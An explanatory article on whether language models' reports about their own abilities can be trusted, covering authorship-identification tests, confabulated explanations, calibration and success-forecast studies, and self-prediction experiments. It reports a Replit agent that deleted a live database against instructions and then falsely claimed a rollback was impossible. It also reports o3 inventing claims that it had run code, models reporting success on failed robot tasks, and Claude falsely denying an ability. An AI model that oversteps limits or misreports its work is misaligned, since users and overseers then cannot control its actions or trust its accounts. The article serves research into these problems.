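# How reliable are language models' reports about their own abilities and where those abilities came from?

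## What is being asked when a model is asked about its own abilities?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are language models with further training in conversation. They readily give fluent answers to questions about themselves, such as whether they can play chess, how they added two numbers or where their knowledge of Finnish comes from. Any statement that a model makes about itself, true or false, is a self-report. People rely on self-reports when they decide which work to give a model, and researchers sometimes use them as evidence of what happens inside one. But a fluent self-report may be unreliable. The training text contains many descriptions of language models, so a model could produce a plausible account of itself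 without drawing on any fact about itself in particular.

### A test of authorship

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted passages from her unpublished drafts into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released that month, and asked who wrote them. She describes the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. One passage was the first 125 words of a column about foreign political television. Claude named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Piper did not find this especially strange, since much of her writing is online and a political column narrows the field. It was harder to explain how Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review (a genre she had never published in), about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a fifteen-year-old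 college application essay. ChatGPT also got the film review and the essay right. A week earlier the previous Claude model, Opus 4.6, had attributed the film review to someone else.

These results would be trivial if the model had identified Piper from information in her account. To guard against this, she kept the memory feature off and used incognito mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and she got it again through the API, the programming interface that bypasses the chat application. A reader who commented on the article had encountered this kind of leak. When he tried to repeat the test, the model kept naming Alexander and Yglesias until he deleted a list of writers he liked from his saved preferences. After that, it named Piper every time.

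Claude did not identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. Given a close friend's messages from a private chat channel, it failed to name the friend and instead guessed two other members of the channel, including Piper. Given more passages, it guessed more mutual friends. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from their social circles.

The models also gave reasons for their verdicts. Claude justified its verdict on the film review, which was about *To Be or Not to Be*, by claiming that effective altruists (members of a charity-minded movement that Piper writes about) famously love that film. Piper doubts that they do. ChatGPT said the application essay was plainly by someone who would end up explaining complex policy ideas for a living. Piper called such justifications "often absolute nonsense". She thought the skill was real but that the models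 constructed their reasons after the fact.

Other people soon got similar results. Patrick Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, gave Opus 4.7 two paragraphs he had written on 17 April 2026 about a jiu-jitsu sweep, a subject he had barely mentioned online, if at all. The model reliably named him, although he considers himself one of the most minor internet personalities. He had told it in the prompt that it had succeeded at this before, which might have helped, but the prompt without the paragraphs never produced his name. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science-fiction novel to identify her, and as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother with the most specific biographical details removed. The test in Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult*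 (2026) is weaker evidence, because Tom Chivers used part of a book he had published in 2019, which may well have been in the training text.

The next model, Opus 4.8, seemed to do worse. After Anthropic released it in late May, users who tried their old prompts on it reported many more refusals. One user whom Opus 4.7 had identified got no correct answers. Another needed four turns of persuasion to get any guesses, and his name was not among the first twenty, though the same model had earlier named him from 500 words of a different text. These users each ran only a handful of trials, on their own prose. In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test in *Frontier models need only one text*, using 15,136 peer reviews written for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. With no web access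 and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, for 5%.

### Ability, process, origin

A conversation like Piper's can contain three kinds of self-report. An *ability claim* is a statement that the model can or cannot do a task. Stevens describes a false one, in which Claude tends to insist that it can't do the task even though it reliably named him. His prompt got him an answer without coaxing, though some others who used it had to encourage the model first. A *process claim* is a statement about how the model produced a particular answer, such as the remark about effective altruists and their favourite film. An *origin claim* is a statement about how the model acquired the ability, which here might be "I can recognise authors because I learned from a great deal of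 signed writing."

People tend to judge the three kinds of claim together. They trust a model's explanation because it performs well, or doubt its performance because its explanation is silly. Piper's case is a warning against both inferences. Each kind of claim also has to be checked against different evidence.

A claim about an ability is the easiest to check, because anyone can run the model on the task and count its successes. The count can mislead, though, if the model favours certain answers. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Olli Järviniemi gave the model a single sentence, saying that a topic had come up in a discussion with his mother, and demanded that it guess the author. When the model complied, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander. It leans towards writers from the rationalist community, a circle of bloggers and forum users interested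 in reasoning and AI, and will sometimes be right simply because one of its favourites wrote the text. Piper's name also came up for a text that her friend had written. But this bias would explain little of a 55% success rate over reviews by 3,342 different people.

A model's failures are harder to interpret than its successes. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Fable 5.2 on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Anthropic's coding tool, but on only 14 of the same comments when they used the API. A refusal or an "I can't do that" may therefore reflect the setting and wording of the request, and is weak evidence of whether the model has the ability.

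Checking process claims requires examining the model's internal computation. A language model is a large network of simple calculations. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay fixed and are the same for every user. Its *activations* are the numbers the network computes from the text it is given, and they change with every word. Whatever process led from 125 words about television to the name Kelsey Piper took place in the activations of that conversation. Researchers who have the weights can record those activations, or alter them and see how the output changes.

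A *counterfactual test* changes one suspected cause and checks whether the behaviour changes. Someone without access to a model's weights can still run one by changing the input, and Järviniemi ran two. Opus 4.7 had named him as the author of an essay about programming a player for the card game Goofspiel, with remarks such as "I recall Olli Järviniemi has written about Goofspiel". He removed the paragraph that revealed which game it was, and the model still named him six times out of six. With another essay, he cut sentences from the end until the model stopped identifying him. Removing one particular sentence reduced the identifications from six in twelve to none. In that sentence he admits to worrying that other people would dismiss a certain kind of evidence. This has little to do with the essay's topic, so he suspects that the model was relying partly on his style.

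The Goofspiel result proves that the clue was unnecessary, but the clue may still have had an effect when it was present, because a text can contain several clues, any one of which would be enough.

The same method works at scale. Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and to give reasons. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts that were human in both ideas and wording, Opus 5.5 argued from a date that the text must predate language models. But the dates seldom decided its verdicts. When the researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, at most four of its 190 verdicts changed on either the wording or the ideas, no more than change when the same prompt is run twice. So the dates probably don't explain why, on texts where a model had written up a person's ideas, Opus 5.5's accuracy about the wording was 35% when it used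 this argument and 80% otherwise. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same replacement turned 29 verdicts about the ideas from human to AI. "The date gave it away" could therefore describe one model's process accurately and another's poorly, and a reader couldn't tell which from the explanation alone.

The model might be better placed than an outsider to explain its output, since the process took place inside it. Another reader of The Argument reported asking an earlier Claude model about this. The answer, he wrote, was that it keeps no memory of its state while acting and reconstructs a plausible reason from the input and the output. That answer is itself a process claim and needs the same checking as any other. It also overstates the technical limits. During a conversation, the model computes each new word using activations from earlier words, so information about how the name came up may still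 be available when the user asks why. Experiments would be needed to show whether the explanation uses that information.

Asking where an ability came from is different, because the question is about training, which ended before the conversation began. Training has two main phases. In *pretraining*, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. *Post-training* turns the result into an assistant, using chosen dialogues, people's preferences between answers, and tasks with a reward for success. An ability can come from either phase or both, and post-training can also teach a model to decline tasks that it could do.

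Training sums the effects of all these adjustments in the weights and leaves the model no log of which document caused each one or when. The model may still have learned facts about its training from published descriptions, as a person knows their birthplace from being told.

The best-supported explanation for author recognition is that models name people whose writing was plentiful in the pretraining text. The results for Piper's friends fit this explanation. So do the Reddit results of Desai and colleagues, where Fable 5.2 named the writer of 2% of comments by users with no recent activity in the forum in question and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts there in a year. A reader of Piper's article suggested another explanation: the training text may have included earlier occasions on which she asked an AI to guess an author, and the model may have learned that people who do this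 are often Kelsey Piper. That would explain why her name came up for a friend's messages. It can't explain every case, since Stevens and thousands of conference reviewers aren't known for asking AIs to guess authors, but it might explain some of Piper's own results, and the transcripts cannot rule that out. The companies do not open their pretraining text to outsiders, so Desai and colleagues had to use proxies, such as how often a reviewer's name occurs near the name of a machine-learning conference in a public collection of web text. That count correlated only modestly, at 0.31, with how often the model named the reviewer.

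The decline that users saw in Opus 4.8 raises a similar difficulty. Users disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hold back, whether a different mix of training text had weakened the skill, or whether the model was somewhat worse in general. All three would look much alike to someone chatting with the model. Saying that the skill "emerged" doesn't help either, because the word can mean that an ability appeared abruptly as models grew or that nobody set out to train it.

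### When the explanation comes from somewhere else

Psychologists studied unreliable explanations long before chatbots existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study they had disguised as a consumer survey. Shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best in quality and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it could have had an effect when interviewers asked them directly.

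The shoppers gave sincere answers. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation use the same everyday theories as an onlooker to judge which causes are plausible, rather than inspecting the process that led to their choice. They then report that judgment as if they had observed the cause. On this view, people sometimes get their reasons right, but only because the real cause happens to be the plausible one.

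An explanation that is plausible and given without intent to deceive, but does not come from the real cause, is called *confabulation*. The remark about effective altruists and old films looks like an example. Three other terms describe what a better report would need.

- A *faithful explanation* names what actually changed the behaviour. Had Opus 4.7 pointed to the sentence whose removal ended the identifications, its explanation of that guess would have been faithful, even if it had hit on the sentence by luck.
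- *Introspection* asks for more. It is a report about an internal state that is caused by that state, and not by general knowledge of how such systems behave.
- *Privileged access* is information about itself that a model can use and an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence cannot. Researchers look for it by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it.

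Faithfulness, introspection and privileged access don't always occur together. A confabulated explanation may turn out to be faithful, as Nisbett and Wilson allowed. An introspective report might give no privileged access, if an outside observer could have worked out the same thing.

### Whether a report tracks its cause

In all of these cases, it is useful to ask whether a report *tracks* a cause, meaning that the report would have been different had the cause been different. The shoppers' explanations fail this test because the position of the stockings influenced their choices but didn't appear in their reasons. Opus 5.5's argument from dates probably fails it too, though less obviously. Once every year in a document reads 2026, the model can hardly keep arguing that the text is old, so its explanation presumably changes while its verdict stays the same. The explanation depends on the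 document's wording, but the verdict has some other cause.

A report can be true without depending on the fact it describes. Suppose Claude tells everyone who asks that it cannot identify people from their prose. This is correct for Piper's friends but wrong for Piper and Stevens. Because Claude says the same thing to everyone, even the friends learn nothing from it. The origin claim about signed writing is quite likely true of Opus 4.7, but it has the same weakness. A model that explains its skills from general knowledge about language models would give the same answer even if Anthropic had instead trained it to name authors during post-training.

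Some self-reports do vary with the facts. Desai and colleagues gave models only a person's name or username and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 later named the author of 76% of the reviews by conference reviewers it had rated 3, and of none by those it had rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better guide than recent posting activity to which accounts it identified. In a random pair of one account it identified and one it did not, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time, compared with 78% for a ranking by posting activity. These results are very different from the blanket denial that Stevens describes. They do not yet prove introspection, because one model's ratings also predict which authors a different model will recognise, and a shared sense of who has written a lot online could explain much of the success.

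## Can a model tell which tasks it will succeed at?

The familiarity ratings that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 gave to authors' names were modest forecasts of success. People who give work to a model would like similar forecasts for programming or mathematics, preferably before the model has spent much time on the task. If the model states these forecasts as probabilities, researchers can score them over hundreds of tasks rather than debate a single case.

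### Overconfidence and ranking

A forecaster has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities agree with its actual success rates, so that it completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. Much of the research reports two simpler figures. *Overconfidence* is the mean predicted probability of success minus the share of tasks the model actually solved. For N tasks, where pᵢ is the probability given to task i and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

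(p₁ + … + p_N)/N − (y₁ + … + y_N)/N.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. It depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their level. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model gives its chances of solving five tasks as 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and it solves only the first and third. Its mean prediction is 0.76 and its success rate is 0.4, so it is badly overconfident, by 0.36. It still ranks the tasks well. Of the six ways to pair a solved task with a failed one, the solved task has the higher prediction in five and ties in one. Counting the tie as half gives 5.5 out of 6, or about 0.92.

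Someone who knew the model's record could subtract 0.36 from each prediction, which would remove the overconfidence without changing the ranking. A model that predicts 40% for every task has no overconfidence over these five tasks, but its AUROC is 0.5. Its forecasts are useless for choosing between the tasks, and subtracting a constant wouldn't change that.

AUROC also depends on the tasks, because a mixture of trivial and impossible ones is easy to rank. Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings had an AUROC of about 0.89 on Reddit accounts, but some belonged to prolific writers and others to people who had hardly posted. The same model might do much worse on tasks that all look equally hard.

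### Forecasts before the attempt

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did the early work on this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They distinguished P(True), the probability that an answer the model has already written is correct, from P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model knows the answer, estimated before it writes one. They trained models to predict P(IK). This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

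*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also tested whether models can predict their success before attempting a task, this time in programming. It covered Meta's Llama models from Llama 3 to Llama 4, OpenAI's from GPT-4o to GPT 5.1, and Anthropic's from Claude 3.5 to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. All of these are older than the Claude models in Piper's test.

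Their first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks of BigCodeBench, a standard test set. The researchers showed a model one task, told it not to solve it, and warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. They asked only for its chance of success as a percentage. The model attempted the task separately. Some of these models can reason at length in hidden text before they answer, and the researchers turned this off so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its prediction.

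Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC, which measures the quality of the ranking, seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend on either measure, yet several of them ranked the tasks better than most of the Claude models. Better programming ability evidently doesn't automatically make a model better at predicting its own success.

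In the second experiment, a model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers urged the model in the prompt to learn from its failures. They drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, and ran all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. (They adjusted the set for GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) Accepting every offer or declining every offer would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per offer.

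GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the same share as a perfect forecaster, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also learned to make much more money. All of them still predicted success more than half the time, even after failing half the tasks in the sequence.

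The successful models mostly learned caution, since their AUROC rose only slightly. Caution alone would not have made money, because a model that declined half the contracts at random would still earn nothing on average. Sonnet 3.5 made money because it could already rank the tasks to some extent by how likely it was to succeed, and this ranking began to affect its decisions once it stopped accepting nearly everything.

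One might suspect that the percentages are decoration, unconnected to whatever governs the model's choices. Barkan and colleagues checked this by looking for a threshold in each model's decisions, and found that a model nearly always accepted when its stated chance was above the threshold and declined when it was below. Because a win and a loss are the same size, a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept anything above 50%. The models demanded more, which amounts to an aversion to risk. To see how much, write u(w) for the value of having w dollars. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally good:

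p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

If, for example, a model with no money yet has a threshold of 70%, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Losing a dollar then counts about 2.3 times as much as winning one. With utilities calculated this way, the decisions were close to rational given the stated percentages, and went wrong because those percentages were too high.

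This is evidence that a model's stated percentages are related to its behaviour, but it is weaker than it might seem. The required format put the percentage directly before the decision, so a model could pass the test by staying consistent with what it had just written. The contracts also only involved tasks that either all the models could do or none could, so a general sense of what is hard for language models would be enough to pass. The test therefore does not show whether a model predicts its own success better than another model could.

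### Forecasts during and after the work

One would expect a model's forecasts to improve as it works, since a programmer who has found a bug can judge the chance of fixing it better than one who has read only the complaint. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues ran ten models as *agents*, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls and had to estimate its chance of success after each one and again after submitting its solution. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the task.

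The final ranking was significantly better than the one after the first step for only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning). All the Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their AUROC rose early and later fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which improved the ranking. But it also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, until the two groups were hard to tell apart by confidence. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The models that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest.

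Somewhat newer models give similar results before and after the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote the solution, called a patch, and other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the issue and the existing code. Others reviewed the finished patch, with either a neutral prompt or an instruction to look for bugs first. None of the estimating agents could run the tests.

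| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

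Gemini's 99% is too high to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. For all three models, the ranking was slightly worse after reading the finished patch, though with 100 tasks the differences are well within chance. One case suggests how reading the patch could make an estimate worse. Before starting work on support for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in another program. After the work, a reviewer found the patch's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but it failed. The plausible code seems to have distracted the reviewer from the difficulty that the earlier agent had noticed.

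The instruction to search for bugs made every model less overconfident. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on faulty ones, which is close to subtracting a constant, and an ordinary statistical correction of the original forecasts gave better calibration. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on faulty ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops on faulty patches suggest that the instruction helped these two models tell faulty patches from working ones, although neither difference was statistically significant.

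Asking a second company's model would not have helped much either. Before the work, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, so the problem was not simply that models favour their own work.

The results from partway through tasks are more puzzling, because confidence moved in the opposite direction from that of the Sonnet models in the earlier study. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of success when the agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending ten points below its actual success rate, so the paper's claim to find overconfidence in all results is slightly too strong. The estimates also dropped slightly more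 on successes than on failures, whereas accurate estimates would have dropped more on failures.

The studies used different models and also asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent for a number while it was working, then let it continue. Kaddour and colleagues gave the partial work to an assessor and told it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. It is quite possible that an unfinished task looks promising to the agent doing it and alarming to a critic, and that neither impression predicts the outcome well.

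Nobody has paid programmers to make the same forecasts, so we don't know how well people would do on these tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite research in which models ranked their chances on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), however, tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that most scored well below 36 human participants in "metacognition" and "self-awareness". These scores are hard to interpret as measures of forecasting. In the test of whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge, the model answers a difficult question and then says whether it knows how to solve it. It gets credit for saying yes after a correct answer or no after a wrong one, so a model that always says yes scores exactly as high as its accuracy, without any self-knowledge. The human self-awareness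 score also includes recognising one's own writing, for which Li and colleagues simply gave people 100%.

### Where the signal could come from

Where the models rank tasks better than chance, they could be doing so without self-knowledge. The most obvious source of information is the task itself. A request that involves an obscure library or a dozen conditions is visibly difficult, and the pretraining text contains plenty of discussion of what programmers and language models find hard.

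*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests how much an agent's forecasts depend on visible difficulty by comparing repeated attempts at the same task, which holds difficulty constant. It uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and two small agents built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that had not yet been trained in forecasting. In the first steps of an attempt, the agents' confidence separated tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail with an AUROC of about 0.83. Among repeated attempts at the same task, the figures were only 0.61 and 0.46. Even when the comparison covered all steps, the agents reached only 0.65, while a baseline that used only the number of steps so far reached 0.75 and 0.68, presumably because a long attempt is often one that has got stuck. The agents could judge fairly well which chores were hard, but they could tell very little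 about how the current attempt was going.

For questions of fact, there is evidence of a more internal source. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), examined the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models as they processed the names of films, cities, songs and athletes. They found *features*, recurring directions in the activations, that became active for names the models could recall facts about, and others that became active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names made a chat model decline questions it could normally answer, and strengthening the one for familiar names made it invent facts about people who don't exist.

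So at least some models compute whether they recognise a name, and that computation affects whether they claim to know the answer. A similar computation might explain the familiarity ratings for authors. But a model can recognise a footballer without knowing where he was born, and recognition would then make a confident wrong answer more likely. It is also unclear whether models compute anything similar for programming tasks, where no single name determines whether they will succeed.

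### Training a model to judge itself

If a model's activations contain useful information that its words don't convey, training might teach the model to express it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tried this with small open models, Qwen3 and OLMo2, of up to 14 billion weights. Before answering a question, the model had to choose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

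To label the right decision for each question, the researchers had the original model attempt it five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct. Multiple-choice science questions required three correct attempts, because guessing often succeeds on them. The researchers then compared two kinds of post-training. *Supervised* training adjusts the model's weights to make a set of examples more probable. Each example contained either the right decision alone or a rationale followed by the decision, and the rationale came from the model itself or from a stronger "teacher" model. In *reinforcement* training, the model writes its own rationale and decision and receives a reward of +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it does not.

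Their main score, macro-F1, averages how well the model handles the questions it should solve and the questions it should delegate. A model that always chooses to solve gets nothing for the second half, however able it is. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics the results were:

| Training | Macro-F1 | Solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Supervised, decision only | 0.41 | 13% |
| Supervised, own rationale | 0.65 | 95% |
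| Supervised, teacher's rationale | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement | 0.80 | 101% |

The right-hand column matters because the same weights judge the question and solve it, so training that makes the bare word "delegate" more probable also changes how the model produces worked solutions. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions and learns to pick out exactly those 60, but its solving ability falls to 10. Its self-assessment now matches the original labels perfectly but is wrong about at least 50 questions. Yang and colleagues therefore retested every model after training and judged its decisions against what it could do at that point. As decision-only training went on, a model could fit the old labels more closely while losing the ability they described.

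Averaged over six models, decision-only training preserved 34% of problem-solving ability in mathematics and 20% in science, while reinforcement training preserved all of it. Reinforcement training uses text the model produces and penalizes drifting far from the original model, both of which could help preserve ability. Adding the same kind of penalty to supervised training did not close the gap, so the penalty isn't the whole explanation. On science questions, however, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly better at judging itself after supervised training with rationales than after reinforcement training.

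A result from the same 4-billion-weight model shows why the overall rate of acceptance is a poor measure of whether a model can tell which questions it will solve. After supervised training with a teacher's rationales, the model chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. Yet it made the right choice on only 79.0% of questions, slightly less than the 81.8% it would have scored by choosing to solve every one. Reinforcement training raised the share of right choices to 87.8%.

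Even before the training, some useful information was available that the models' answers left out. Yang and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate predictor, to judge questions without changing the model. On mathematics, the probe scored about 0.70 for both models tested, while the models' own decisions before training scored just over 0.50. Part of that gap may come from the models' bias towards accepting everything, and the probe may have picked up general difficulty more than anything about the particular model.

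The trained judgment also carried over to unfamiliar tasks. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, the 4-billion-weight model chose to attempt 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest. Before this training, models of two sizes chose to attempt every programming problem, but on average solved only 56% and 68% on the first try. Training on mathematics or science alone made them more selective on programming problems and raised their scores from 0.36 and 0.41 to as high as 0.64 and 0.63. It is not yet known whether the method works equally well on the largest commercial models, or on tasks that take hours, each of which would have to be attempted several times for labelling.

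### Ability claims in conversation

Most users never ask a model for its probability of success. Instead, they read passing remarks such as "I've tested this and it works", which also implies that the model is able to test things.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described many remarks of this kind in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). The early version of OpenAI's o3 that it tested had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run some. In one exchange, the model said it had got its figures by running a program on a MacBook Pro outside the chat. When users questioned such claims, it tended to defend them with more invented details. One explanation Transluce considered is that o3 loses access to its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asks how it got a result, it has no record to consult and may give the account a programmer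 usually would.

Models that do have tools can be just as wrong about the outcome. *From Language to Action* (2026) had several models control a simulated robot and compared each model's report of whether it had completed a task with the actual state of the simulation. Every model that failed at least once reported success on some of its failures, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. Claude never failed, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have reported a failure. These reports were about finished tasks and were not predictions, but a user who relies on them to decide what the robot can do will overrate it in the same way.

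Models also sometimes deny abilities they have. Claude, for example, told Stevens that it could not identify an author, then went on to name the author. A more serious case came in July 2025, when the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing, then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, was impossible in this case. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked.

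Whether a rollback was possible depended on how Replit had set up its service. A model can know this from training only if its training text described the service correctly, so the agent would have had to look it up or try a rollback. Some denials instead come from stock phrases about their own limits that models learn during training. A false denial is harder to discover than a false boast. Code that o3 never ran will eventually give a wrong result, but if Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have started rebuilding his data by hand and might never have learned that the saved version existed.

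## Does a model have inside information about itself?

A model that ranks its chances of success fairly well may know no more about itself than a well-informed outsider does. To test whether it has privileged access, researchers check whether it predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider that has studied the same records of that behaviour.

### The privileged-access test

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this idea into an experiment with four steps:

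1. Give model A many prompts and record its answers.
2. Train A on questions about those answers, such as whether its output for a given prompt would be an odd or an even number.
3. Train another model, B, on the same questions and the same correct answers, which are still about A.
4. Test both models on A's behaviour with kinds of prompt that neither met in training.

In one example, model A would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", so the right answer to a question about the second character of its response is "u". The researchers asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just continue the sentence. The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning.

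Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The comparison with an outsider came out as follows:

| | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicts itself better than other models predict it, so general ability can't explain the difference. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples, so a lack of training data doesn't explain it either. The advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5, the weakest model.

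A further result suggests that the models were using more than remembered facts about themselves. The training examples contained model A's most likely answer to each prompt but never how likely it was. Suppose a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%. A perfect forecast of the second character of its answer would give "a" a 70% chance. On questions of this kind, Llama's average error in forecasting these frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training across models.

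The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. Models could not beat guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their response, the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The training also did not consistently improve results on most of the other self-knowledge tests in the study.

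This pattern fits *self-simulation*, the mechanism that Binder and colleagues suggest, in which A internally computes the answer it would give and then reports the property in question. B can't simulate A this way, because running B produces B's own answer. Self-simulation could work when the answer is a single word or number, but it is unlikely to work when the question is about the hero of a story who first appears in the third sentence. If self-simulation is the mechanism, the result also has limited practical value, as the researchers acknowledge, because anyone who wants to know what a model would answer can give it the prompt.

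### When the outsider is a close relative

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training text and design. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that such differences may let a model predict its own outputs better than another model's without any introspection. A fairer test would use an outside model that is nearly the same as the one whose outputs are being predicted.

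Song and colleagues made this kind of comparison for knowledge of grammar. Researchers can test whether a model knows that "the keys are on the table" is better English than "the keys is on the table" by measuring which sentence it gives the higher probability, or by asking it. If the model answered by consulting its own knowledge, its answers should agree with its own probabilities more closely than with those of a similar model, but they did not. These were fairly small models that nobody had trained to report on themselves, so the result does not rule out that training could teach them to.

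Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did train models for this and got more encouraging results. They taught several models to describe the features inside Llama-3.1-8B. If a feature is active on the words Tokyo, NYC and Paris, for example, a good description is "city names". Each model received the feature as an input, where a word would normally go.

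The first column below scores, out of 100, how closely the descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions. The second column scores descriptions of whole activations, which the training had not covered. For these, another model used each description to predict how active the described pattern would be on various texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, multiplied by 100.

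| Explaining model | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
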